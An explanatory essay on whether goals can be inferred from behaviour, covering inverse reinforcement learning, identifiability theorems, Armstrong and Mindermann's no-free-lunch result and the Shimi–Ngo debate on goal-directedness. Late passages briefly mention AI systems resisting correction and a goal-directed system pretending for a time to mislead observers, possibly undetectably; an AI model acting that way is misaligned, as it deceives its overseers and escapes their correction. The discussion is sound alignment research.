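# Does inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour require normative assumptions about its cognition?

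## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Inferring a goal from behaviour means working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. People do this with one another all the time, economists do it when they infer preferences from purchases, and since about 2000 computer scientists have written algorithms for it. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Its behaviour depends on both what it wants and how well it thinks, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

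Suppose Ruth walks home from work each evening. At a fork near her office, she could turn right and be home in ten minutes, but she turns left along the river and gets home in twenty-five. One neighbour thinks she likes the river. Another thinks she wants to be home as soon as possible but has never learned that the right-hand street goes through. A third thinks she knows that it does and would rather be home early, but turns left out of habit. All three accounts fit the same facts.

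### Policy, reward function and planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) provides terms for distinguishing these accounts. An environment consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. A **policy**, written π, is the rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet. Ruth's policy covers what she does at the fork on an ordinary Tuesday, in a thunderstorm, and when a friend is pointing to the right. A situation can include the past, so "turn whichever way I turned yesterday" is a policy too.

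A **reward function**, R, represents a goal in numbers. It gives each combination of situation and action a value, between −1 and 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's version. If Ruth likes the river, each step along the water has a high value. If she wants to be home, each minute outdoors has a small negative value.

The **planner**, p, connects an agent's goal to its behaviour by mapping reward functions to policies. It contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limits, including habits and ignorance of the short cut. A planner covers every reward function, including those the agent does not have, so specifying Ruth's planner means specifying what she would do if she wanted other things, such as if she hated water or had to be at the baker's by six. An observer never sees most of this behaviour. At best, he sees one policy, which is the planner's output for a single reward function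 that he does not know either.

A **planner-reward pair** (p, R) is a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also call it a decomposition of the policy. If Ruth likes the river, the pair consists of a reward for riverside steps and a planner that makes no mistakes. If she does not know the short cut, it consists of a reward for early arrival and a planner whose map omits the short cut. If she turns out of habit, the reward is still for early arrival, and the planner repeats yesterday's turn. The observer knows π but neither p nor R, and so has one equation with two unknowns, like someone who has to find two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

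Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed experimental subjects a case very close to Ruth's. On a small grid map, a figure takes a longer route to a vegetarian café, which avoids a doughnut shop. In Ruth's case, the equivalent of the doughnut shop would be a pub on the short street. Some subjects knew that the figure had accurate information and had seen it head for the café before. They rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation, above alternatives that included a liking for long walks. Another 40 subjects saw the same route without that background, on a map where a noodle shop had closed, and wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs (the figure thought the noodle shop was open) and plain preferences more often than temptation. Both groups saw the same path, but they differed in what they knew or could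 suppose about the walker and the shops.

Planners can differ only slightly from one another. *Human irrationality* (2021) builds a range of them by altering one planning rule, which normally values each situation by the best total reward obtainable from there on. Adding randomness to the choice of the best action makes the planner noisy. Distorting the rewards before planning starts can make it weigh losses more heavily than gains. Removing future rewards from the rule makes it greedy, so that it chooses whatever gives the most immediate reward. A greedy Ruth might turn left because the first few yards by the water are pleasant, and regret it twenty minutes later.

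### Inverse reinforcement learning

The technical version of the neighbours' guessing is **inverse reinforcement learning**, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward and looks for a policy that earns a lot of it.) The method also needs a description of the environment and a planner, which its designer usually picks in advance. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, if the reward is zero for everything, any walk home is optimal. Their remedy was to prefer reward functions that separate the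 observed policy as sharply as possible from inferior ones.

Inferring a goal is harder than copying behaviour, but a goal can carry over to new environments. Once Ruth moves to another town, a record of her turns is useless, though knowing that she likes water still helps. Armstrong and Mindermann mention this transfer as one reason for wanting the reward function. Another is that a machine may have to do better than the person it learned from.

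Since nobody is optimal every evening, a common assumption is **noisy rationality**: the agent picks better options more often, with a probability that rises exponentially in their value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe it as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning, where it goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality. In symbols,

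P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c)),

where P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, U(c) is the value the agent expects from it, and β is the sharpness of the choice. With only two options, whose values differ by Δ, the formula becomes

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · Δ)).

For a difference of 1 and a sharpness of 2, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.135), so the agent takes the better option about 88% of the time. At a sharpness of zero the agent chooses at random, and as sharpness grows it gets closer to always taking the better option. The 88% depends only on the product of β and Δ, so a difference of 2 with a sharpness of 1 gives the same result. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether Ruth has a mild preference and acts on it carefully or has a strong one and acts on it carelessly.

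The assumption strongly affects which goal we infer. Suppose that Ruth turns left ten evenings running. If the short street were really better for her, by a difference of 1 at a sharpness of 2, she would have a 12% chance of choosing wrongly on any one evening, and a chance below one in a billion of doing so on all ten. Assuming noisy rationality with these numbers, we would infer that she likes the river. This inference leaves out habit, because it treats her errors as random, while a habit would produce the same error every evening.

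The model is still in everyday use. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats it as the standard account of human decision-making. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of an AI system's outputs. Standard methods use a single fixed β for all the feedback, and the paper proposes varying it according to how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

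### A few evenings and the whole policy

The neighbours have only a finite sample of Ruth's behaviour, a few weeks of evenings. They could learn more by watching longer or by intervening. Someone could show her the short street. If she takes it from then on, ignorance was probably the right account, but if she keeps to her usual route, it was not. The council could also close the river path for a month. A habit might well have shifted by the time the path reopened, while a liking for the water would bring her back. The three accounts, as the neighbours mean them, describe different policies that happen to agree on the evenings observed so far.

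Two of Ng and Russell's algorithms apply when the entire policy is known, and another uses a finite set of observed trajectories, which they regard as the more realistic case. Armstrong and Mindermann deliberately choose the less realistic case and give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment. The observer can already predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching, so any remaining uncertainty about the agent's goals is not due to a lack of data.

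Even knowing what Ruth would do in every situation can leave her goal open. Suppose she always turns left, even when someone has pointed out the short cut, when it is sleeting, when she is late for dinner, or after a month's closure. She would do this if she planned well and loved the river enough, but also if she wanted only to be home and had an unbreakable habit of turning left. Both explanations give the same complete policy, so watching her on more evenings would not show which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without restrictions on the planner, every policy leaves the reward function open in this way.

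### What "internal cognition" can mean

People who argue about goals use "internal cognition" to mean quite different things, so the reply that the answer lies in Ruth's internal cognition is ambiguous.

It can mean the physical mechanism, which is the neurons that fire as she reaches the fork or, for a program, its code. A brain scan or a debugger gives access to this mechanism.

It can also mean an abstract description of the algorithm, such as "she compares the two routes before she sets off" or, of a chess program, "it searches over future moves". Such a description leaves out the hardware, since brains and chips could both carry out the same search. But it still describes what happens inside the agent. Two chess programs might make the same move in a given position even though only one of them searched for it.

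Mental vocabulary can also refer to beliefs and desires that someone ascribes from outside, as when a neighbour says that Ruth thinks the street is a dead end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses it this way in his intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* points out that Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires to systems on the basis of their behaviour and circumstances, which doesn't require examining their internal workings.

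Two people can agree that Ruth's goal depends on her cognition but disagree about how to identify it. One wants to scan her brain, while the other thinks it is enough to watch her walk. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines the assumptions behind both behavioural and mechanistic ways of detecting goals, and finds the matter less simple than either side usually suggests.

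The planner is a mapping from reward functions to policies, which does not exactly fit any of these senses. Many algorithms could compute the same mapping, and many mechanisms could run the same algorithm. An assumption about Ruth's planner is an assumption about her reasoning, but it need not involve any claim about her neurons.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term **normative assumption** for an assumption about the reward function or the planner that cannot be deduced from observation and that lets a method settle on a sensible decomposition. They call it normative because it includes a view about which goals an agent is likely to have and a view about what counts as roughly rational conduct. Someone can hold either view without the other.

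An assumption is normative in this sense only if it meets two conditions. First, no observation could supply it. "Ruth turns left on Sundays too" fails this condition because, although it goes beyond the neighbours' data, watching her on a Sunday would settle it. Second, the assumption must fix what counts as valuing something or as reasoning well. "Ruth follows the same rule when nobody is watching" cannot be observed, by construction, but it fails the second condition because it concerns only what she does.

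Suppose Ruth grumbles at her front door about how late it is, and a neighbour decides that the grumble is better evidence of what she wants than her turn at the fork. He has made a normative assumption with both features. He could record her grumbles and turns for years, and the record still wouldn't show which is better evidence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regards the smoking as regrettable. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

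Noisy rationality arguably belongs here too, at least when a method uses it to determine the goal. Data can show that the formula fits Ruth's turns, but not whether her occasional right turn was a mistake or a wish for a change. Someone might also accept that inferring a goal requires an assumption from beyond the data, but deny that the assumption has to be normative.

To infer a goal from behaviour, must an observer assume something about the agent's reasoning that they could not learn from any amount of behaviour? Or can they infer the goal using only behaviour and general principles, such as a preference for explanations that are simple or that predict well?

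## What do the two sides claim?

Adam Shimi defended something close to the second answer on an online forum for AI safety researchers, and several commenters disagreed with him. They were discussing **goal-directedness**, the degree to which "pursuing a goal" is the right description of a system. Which goal the system pursues is a slightly different question, since Ruth could be strongly goal-directed whether she is after the river or an early supper. But answering either question from behaviour requires working backwards from actions to a purpose, and the same difficulty came up for both.

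Shimi, Collman and colleagues, in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*, describe their project as formalising the intuitions behind goal-directedness and studying its relevance to AI safety. Their posts give each author's ideas and not a consensus, so the argument for the behavioural side is Shimi's own. His main critic was apparently Richard Ngo, whose *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) contains a rival account of agency. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work.)

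### Shimi's argument

Shimi started from two questions that the AI researcher Rohin Shah had asked: whether a very capable AI system has to be goal-directed, and whether it would be safer if it were less so. The answers affect whether researchers should put resources into building AI without goals. Shimi took both questions to be about prediction. On his reading, we want to know how goal-directed a system is because this should help us predict how safe it is and how competitive, meaning how well it performs against the other systems people could build.

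1. Safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does. Two systems with the same policy are equally safe and equally competitive, whatever is inside them.
2. We want a measure of goal-directedness in order to predict safety and competitiveness.
3. Different degrees of goal-directedness go with different degrees of safety and competitiveness.
4. So two systems with the same policy must be equally goal-directed. Otherwise the measure would predict a difference in safety where there is none.

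The third step is easy to overlook, but Shimi made it explicit. Suppose safety (S) is a function of goal-directedness (G), so that S = f(G). If two systems have the same policy, they have the same S. Concluding that they also have the same G requires f to be one-to-one (injective), so that no two values of G give the same S. If a G of 3 and a G of 5 were equally safe, two systems with the same policy could still differ in goal-directedness. Shimi found the assumption plausible because safety and performance seem to vary so much with goal-directedness.

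Shimi's conclusion calls for a **behavioural definition**, under which two systems with the same policy always have the same goal-directedness. A **structural definition** refers to how the system works inside, so two systems with the same policy may differ. Shimi compares a giant lookup table, which lists an action for every situation, with a system that has a little man inside who thinks about what to do. Under the behavioural definition, they are equally goal-directed if they always act alike. He acknowledged that Dennett had already said much the same.

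Shimi separated the definition of goal-directedness from its computation. He thought the definition should mention only complete behaviour, but that computing it would usually have to start from the system's internal structure, because nobody can observe a complete policy. For example, the claim that a program never prints a negative number is entirely about its output, but nobody could check it by running the program on every input, so a sensible person would read the source code. Shimi wanted researchers to decide first which behaviour counts as goal-directed, and then to examine the code or the neural network for whatever bears on that behaviour. He thought it was a mistake, and one he had made himself, to look inside a program for the place where the goals are.

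### Anger and tiredness

The main critic replied that safety depends on other things besides goal-directedness, which he compared to anger. We like to know whether people are angry, partly because it helps us judge whether they are safe to be around. But two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous. For instance, one might be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight.

This undermines the formula S = f(G), because safety now depends on a second quantity. Suppose, crudely, that danger is anger minus tiredness. Someone with an anger of 8 and a tiredness of 5 is as dangerous as someone with an anger of 4 and a tiredness of 1. They aren't equally angry, but anger still helps predict who will hit us. Two AI systems could likewise be equally safe but differ in how goal-directed they are.

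Shimi replied that he would still define anger by behaviour if he only wanted to predict punches. Someone who pretends to be angry and acts exactly as an angry person would in every situation is just as likely to punch him. He also conceded that his original argument "probably fails", but said he still wanted to give two systems with the same behaviour the same goal-directedness.

After this concession, Shimi's conclusion is more of a proposal about how to use a word. However, the example of the tired man doesn't refute it, because he and the calmer man have different policies. They are equally dangerous tonight, but a policy also covers what each would do after a good night's sleep. To refute the conclusion, the critic needs an example of two people who would act alike in every situation but are not equally angry.

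The perfect pretender is such a case if we agree that he isn't angry, as the critic would. The critic predicted that a behavioural definition of anger would miss the facts that anger often makes people fantasise about punching someone and that people can fake it. Shimi allowed that we may care about some things beyond behaviour, such as a person's well-being. He did not think goal-directedness was one of them, because he thought it mattered for its effects on safety and competitiveness. So the pretender only counts against Shimi if we want the concept of goal-directedness for something other than predicting what a system will do.

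### AlphaGo with and without search

The critic's next example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through many possible continuations of a game and selects moves that do well in a lot of them. It includes a value network, a neural network that estimates how good a position is. This network can play without the search, by picking the move that leads to the position it rates highest, and the critic noted that it still plays very well. He thought it would be difficult to tell from their play that the full program and the network alone were thinking in different ways, but knowing this would be very useful for predicting their moves in positions nobody had seen them play.

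He is surely right about prediction. In some positions, an attractive move loses by force twenty moves later. If we know that one program looks ahead and the other hardly does, we have a good idea which is more likely to play that move. We might not be able to tell this from a record of a hundred ordinary games.

But the example only works because the two programs play differently in at least one position. If they made the same move in every position, knowing which one was searching would not help us predict anything. Since their policies differ, a behavioural definition can give them different degrees of goal-directedness. Shimi had said that knowing a system's internal structure helps to extrapolate its behaviour, perhaps more efficiently than other methods. AlphaGo is good evidence for that, and for the view that an observer with a limited record should examine the system's internals,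 but it doesn't show that goal-directedness consists in anything beyond the complete policy.

The disagreement arose partly because Shimi used "internal" to mean the physical mechanism, while his critic used it to mean an abstract description of the algorithm, such as "it searches over possible games".

### The lookup table

Two systems that behave the same in every situation, although only one of them thinks, would count against Shimi. The lookup table is supposed to provide such a case, but the critic did not accept it. He couldn't see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems with exactly the same behaviour unless they were doing basically the same thinking. An infinite table would do it in theory, but he held that arguments about infinite cases often mislead us about finite ones. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer that her concept of length is no good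 because it breaks down near the speed of light, when she only needs it to make parts that fit.

The numbers support him. A device that has received just 100 yes-or-no signals could have had any of 2^100 histories, more than 10^30, and a table of its behaviour would need an entry for each. A person takes in far more than 100 signals on the way to work, so nobody will ever meet a lookup table that behaves like Ruth.

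Simpler, finite systems can also behave identically while working differently inside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives an example from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of internal states, and accepts or rejects the whole string. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. In a nondeterministic one, a symbol may lead to several, and the machine accepts the string if any possible path ends in an accepting state. A deterministic automaton can emulate a nondeterministic one by keeping track of every state the other could be in. The two then accept exactly the same strings, so the emulator behaves like a nondeterministic automaton even though its mechanism is deterministic. Emulating a machine with 20 states may take up to 2^20 states,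 or about a million. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for generally intelligent systems.

If the critic is right, any two intelligent systems that could really be built and that behaved identically would also think in basically the same way. That would help Shimi too, because a behavioural and a structural definition could then both treat the systems alike, and the lookup table, the most awkward case for a behavioural definition, would no longer matter. This doesn't seem to have bothered the critic much. He said he still didn't know what Shimi meant by a "definition" or why they should look for one. In his view, people think about goal-directedness partly in terms of behaviour and partly in terms of cognition, which are two levels of description for one pattern in the world.

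### Do goals cause behaviour?

Another commenter objected to the form of Shimi's argument, using two made-up properties. The same objection can be made with a suitcase. Whether a suitcase fits in the overhead locker depends on its size, not on who made it. We might still use the brand to predict whether it will fit, because each maker has its usual sizes. But it would be wrong to conclude that the brand depends only on the size, because the maker determines the size and two makers can produce cases of the same size.

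The commenter thought that a system's goals cause its behaviour, and that its behaviour makes it safe or dangerous. Different causes can have the same effect, so two systems could differ in goal-directedness and still behave alike. On this view, Ruth's love of the river and her unbreakable habit are different facts about her, even if either one would send her left in exactly the same situations.

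The same commenter also rejected the one-to-one assumption. An AI system without goals might be as dangerous as one that pursues a harmful goal if, like nuclear weapons, it could make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. Goal-directedness would then be one of several possible causes of danger.

Shimi accepted these criticisms, which do defeat his inference but don't prove that goals are causes. Someone who follows Dennett can say that ascribing a goal to a system means describing a pattern in what it does. A ship's zigzag course doesn't cause its turns, because the course is just the turns taken together. The commenter assumed that goals are not like this by drawing a diagram with goals at the start and behaviour after them. The commenter was quite open to the idea that goal-directedness must have a behavioural definition, but thought that Shimi had given no good reason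 to believe it.

Shimi resisted only one criticism. The commenter said that goal-directedness matters mainly because humans may have it, since researchers want to build AI that does what people want, and that aim makes sense only if people want things. If this is why we need the concept, it is much less clear that behaviour should define it. Shimi answered that his questions were about AI systems. After the commenter suggested that he find another name for whatever he was formalising, he admitted that he had answered too quickly and that many of his own examples and intuitions came from humans. He still preferred to begin with simpler systems. But his admission weakens his reply about the pretender, because with people we often care whether they want something or are only acting as if they did.

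### The view as Shimi restated it

Shimi originally thought his main critic believed that something besides behaviour mattered for goal-directedness. After talking to Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, he decided he had misunderstood. He now thought the critic agreed that behaviour is what matters, but found it very hard to extract the relevant information from behaviour. On this reading, any meaningful way of computing goal-directedness "will require normative assumptions about the cognition of the system, at an abstract level".

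Shimi was describing someone else's view in his own words, and he offered to arrange a call in case he had got it wrong. He disagreed with the view as he described it, because he believed that behaviour alone could reveal many interesting parts of goal-directedness. But he now thought his own case was "far less settled" than he had assumed, and he acknowledged that complex properties of systems have usually been hard to compute from behaviour alone.

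Ngo makes a related claim in his own essay. He objects to defining an agent as something that maximises a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. He grants that Dennett's intentional stance can be useful for prediction, but only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We know this about people and thermostats, but may not know it about an enormous neural network. He adds that neither approach allows for bounded rationality, in which a system tries to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it. He says that to find such a system's goals, we must examine the structure of its cognition and not treat it as a black box.

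Ngo therefore proposes six abilities that make a system goal-directed, each a matter of degree. The system understands that it is part of the world and affects it. It considers a wide range of plans, chooses between them by the value of their outcomes, and takes account of effects that are distant or far in the future. It is unified in pursuing the plan it judges best, and it adapts the plan as circumstances change. A calculator probably has none of these abilities, while a satnav that sends drivers round a traffic jam has a little of the ability to choose plans by their outcomes. Ngo offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition.

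Applying the list to Ruth shows how his approach differs from Shimi's. Suppose again that she would turn left in every possible situation. If she compares the two routes and prefers the river, she scores well on considering plans and on choosing by outcomes. If an unbreakable habit makes her turn left before she has thought about it, she scores badly on both, at least at the fork. Shimi's principle requires the same score in both cases.

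Ngo's recommendation also differs from Shimi's paraphrase of it. Ngo wants us to examine a system's cognition, which may reveal new facts. The paraphrase is about making an assumption, and if that assumption is normative, no observation could have supplied it. Someone could agree with Ngo and hope that a good enough brain scan would make assumptions unnecessary. But a scan wouldn't show that considering many plans is part of having a goal. That claim has to come from Ngo's list, which is arguably itself a normative assumption.

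### Shimi's assumptions

Another commenter connected the dispute with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, often called a no-free-lunch theorem. The commenter expected behavioural approaches to goal-directedness to face the same problem that Armstrong found for values, which is that without a sufficiently strong normative assumption, we can assign any goal to a system based on its behaviour.

Shimi called this a very good point but thought he could avoid the problem. His behavioural approach included taking the intentional stance towards the system as well as looking at its behaviour, and he said that taking this stance already involves rather strong normative assumptions.

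This seems to me the most important reply in the exchange, because anyone who makes it accepts that behaviour is not enough on its own. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as rational. In the terms of planner and reward, he has restricted the planner before looking for the reward. When Ruth keeps turning left, he will look for something that makes turning left sensible, such as a love of the river, rather than a habit that defeats her own purposes. His assumption about how her actions relate to her goals did not come from her actions.

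A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested a different restriction. The commenter argued that goals have a special structure, for example that they can be stated briefly, so there aren't very many to choose from. If so, the intentional stance would need less prior knowledge about a system's goals than Ngo believed. This proposal relies on a general preference for simplicity rather than a view about good reasoning, so it is closer to what a defender of inferring goals from behaviour needs.

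### What still divides them

About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier ideas confused and thanked Ngo for his comments. He denied being a behaviourist, someone who thinks we can do without mental constructs, and repeated that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure. He had also come to see more value in asking what a system could justifiably believe, given its training data and how it learned.

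His reason for starting with behaviour had also changed. Earlier he had argued that goal-directedness must depend on behaviour because safety does. His new argument, which is more modest and harder to reject, was that researchers worry about a certain range of behaviours, such as resisting correction, and don't yet know which behaviours belong in it. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways, so a clearer idea of the range would help whichever definition is right.

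One reader asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could act in any way it was physically capable of, at least for a while, if this helped it mislead someone. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act in a goal-directed way to achieve its goal, though he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception. His answer is good if we have the complete policy, which covers the situations in which the system stops pretending. It helps much less if we have only watched the system for a month, because it may have been pretending the whole time.

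By this stage both men thought observers would in practice have to look inside systems, and both doubted that anyone could formalise goal-directedness completely. Shimi hoped to break it into parts, some of which might be described mathematically. His critic thought a formal account of human goal-directedness was pretty hopeless and saw no reason why neural networks would be much easier. He also pointed out that people already reason about one another very well without mathematics.

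They still disagreed about whether we can say which behaviour is goal-directed without first explaining how the system thinks. Shimi thought this was the main way he could be wrong. He wrote that researchers should turn to other approaches if nobody can formalise the range of goal-directed behaviours, but he had found no convincing argument that it was impossible. They also disagreed about the perfect pretender and his mechanical equivalents, since Shimi wanted a concept that ignores any difference that never shows in behaviour, while his critic thought of goals as something that goes on inside. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* rejects both programmes and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching a system or by probing its internal states.

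## Can complete knowledge of behaviour settle what an agent wants?

Shimi and his critics argued partly about how little of a policy anyone gets to see. Suppose the neighbours know everything Ruth would do, at every corner and in every kind of weather. How much they can infer about her goal still depends on what they already know about her planner. If they know that she always does what is best for her, or that she errs only in one particular way, they can infer a surprising amount. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the neighbours know nothing about her planner, they can't rule out any reward function.

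### If the agent never makes mistakes

Suppose first that Ruth plans perfectly. Her behaviour still fits more than one reward function. One of them is zero everywhere, the extreme case of the degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these ambiguities matter and which an observer can remove. (A reward function is unidentifiable if the data do not determine it, however much of them we collect.)

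Some ambiguity comes only from how we write rewards down. If four places are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to Ruth, she will behave the same way as if they were worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Adding the same amount to every place gives her that amount wherever she goes, and multiplying by a positive number only changes the units, like counting in pence instead of pounds. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and deal with it by always setting the worst place to 0 and the best to 1.

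Amin and Singh put the all-zero reward in the same category, though it is a slightly odder case. No experiment can rule it out, because someone who cares about nothing may do anything, including walking by the river every evening as if she loved it. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore have to misjudge some people who do care. Amin and Singh let an algorithm return any answer for an indifferent agent.

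Other ambiguity arises because different goals can produce the same behaviour in one environment but not in another. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls can separate the two explanations. In one new maze the agent's route reveals that it values y, and in another it settles for y because y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

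They show that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove all of it. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of places, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until only the best place is left. The same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then has the agent compare every other place with a gamble between those two. If Ruth is indifferent between the short street for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best place and a 40% chance of the worst, the street is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). Each round of gambles halves the remaining uncertainty about all these places at once. With a thousand places, it takes about ten rounds to find the best, ten to find the worst, and seven to measure the others to within 0.01.

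Few experimenters have such powers, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even with the agent's complete policy for a single maze, the best method they tried had a largest error in any square's reward that averaged more than 5.

All of this assumes that the agent is optimal in every environment. If Ruth consistently did whatever was worst for her, the experimenter would go through the same rounds and infer the reverse of her values, so that a street worth 0.6 came out at 0.4. Her choices would never contradict this mistaken result, however many mazes the experimenter added.

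### If we know how the agent errs

Noisily rational agents also make mistakes, but mistakes can be informative if we know how the agent makes them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studied an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. This is called entropy regularisation, and it produces a version of noisy rationality in which choices depend on each action's long-run value. The size of the bonus, λ, corresponds to 1/β in the earlier formula, so a large λ means a careless agent.

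Watching such an agent in one environment leaves a lot open, and Cao and colleagues say exactly how much. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, and let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to the next step's value compared with this one's. Choose any number v(s) you like for each situation. Then the reward function

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the situations that a may lead to)

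produces the observed policy, and v(s) turns out to be the total value the agent expects from s onwards. Take three situations with two actions each. The reward function consists of six numbers, but the policy supplies only three independent ones, since the two probabilities in each situation add up to 1. Three numbers remain free, one for each situation.

An action can be attractive in itself or for what comes later. Ruth may enjoy the first steps of her walk by the water, or put up with them for the view from the bridge. Cao and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments. If one walker cares much less than the other about the bridge because it is ten minutes away, the difference between their choices shows how much of the walk's appeal lies in the future. The behaviour of two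 such agents determines the reward function up to an added constant, provided that some reward function fits both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains further theorems for two and three experts.

These results require the observer to know λ as well as the form of the planner. Doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged, so an observer who did not know λ could not tell the two cases apart, just as an observer could not tell from Ruth's earlier choices whether her preference was mild or she chose carelessly. Cao and colleagues also argue that a popular family of inverse reinforcement learning methods, based on maximum entropy, tacitly treats the agent as short-sighted, an assumption about the planner that users of these methods may not have noticed.

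*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes what behaviour in a single environment leaves undetermined about the reward function, for several kinds of agent. For a noisily rational agent with a known β, two kinds of change to the reward function leave the policy unchanged. One is **potential shaping**, which adds reward when the agent arrives at a place and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with an adjustment for discounting. If Ruth got five points on reaching the bridge and lost them on stepping off, no route would become better or worse. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. An optimal policy is compatible with more reward functions, because it shows only which actions are best and not by how much.

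Skalse and colleagues point out that such ambiguity is often harmless, because any reward function that passes these tests gives the best policy for Ruth in her present town. But it can matter a great deal in a different town. Suppose that walking left brings her to a bench that is free half the time, and that the street is worth 0. She might value the free bench and the occupied bench at 1 each, or the free one at 3 and the occupied one at −1. Left is worth 1 on average in both cases, so she behaves the same way. In a town where the bench is always occupied, left is worth 1 on the first set of values and −1 on the second, so she would walk left in the first case and right in the second.

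These theorems support the view that behaviour can reveal goals, but they take the agent's planner as given. With the planner fixed, the remaining ambiguity is limited, we can describe it exactly, and well-chosen environments remove most of it. Skalse and colleagues say that their results assume the data came from the process that the learning algorithm assumes. They add that people are rarely perfectly optimal or noisily rational in the required way.

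### If we know nothing about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann add a further kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be irrational in unknown ways. Their Theorem 1 concerns the planner-reward pairs that fit a complete policy π, and it has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

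The first part holds because we can choose p to be the planner that turns every reward function, including R, into π. The second part just states what it means for a planner to be able to produce a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

So the neighbours can't rule out that Ruth wants to be home by half past five, to avoid water at all costs, or to reach the opera house in Vienna. For each goal, there is a planner that would send her left along the river every evening. Her policy doesn't restrict her reward function at all, and it restricts her planner very little.

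Excluding planners that ignore their reward, like the implausible one in the proof, doesn't help much. Suppose that Ruth hates water. We can describe a planner that chooses the best action for every other goal but fails for this one and sends her along the river. This planner responds to its reward and is almost always right, yet it still makes a riverside walk compatible with hating water. To exclude it, we have to assume that someone who reasons well about other goals probably reasons well about this one. That assumption may be sensible, but we can't derive it from the policy, which shows only what the planner does with one reward function.

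Watching Ruth in many towns, as Amin and Singh would, does not avoid the theorem either. We can treat all the towns as one large environment and everything she does in them as one large policy, and by the same proof any reward function fits that policy.

In terms of probability, what we need is the chance of seeing the policy if the reward function is R. Armstrong and Mindermann write this as

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

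where the sum runs over all planners. Until we supply P(p), which says how likely each planner is before we look, the left-hand side has no value and behaviour cannot count for or against R.

### The cost of acting on a guess

Someone might hope to act well on Ruth's behalf without knowing her goal, by choosing a policy that isn't too bad whatever she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give a limit on how well this can work. The **regret** of a policy is how much worse it does than the best policy would have done:

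Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that π can expect under R, and V*(R) is the most that any policy could expect. Here π is the policy of whoever acts for Ruth, not her own. The bound is

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R),

with the first maximum taken over all reward functions, and the second over all reward functions and all policies π′. In words, whatever we do, there is a possible goal for which our regret is at least half of the worst regret that anybody could have incurred.

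Suppose that on each of ten evenings a machine opens either the river path or the street for Ruth's walk. If she prefers the river, each river walk is worth 1 and each street walk 0. If she prefers the street, the values swap. The worst possible regret is 10, from giving her the wrong route every time. A machine that opens the river path on seven evenings has a regret of 3 if she prefers the river and 7 if she prefers the street. Splitting the evenings equally gives a regret of 5 either way, and no other plan has a smaller worst case.

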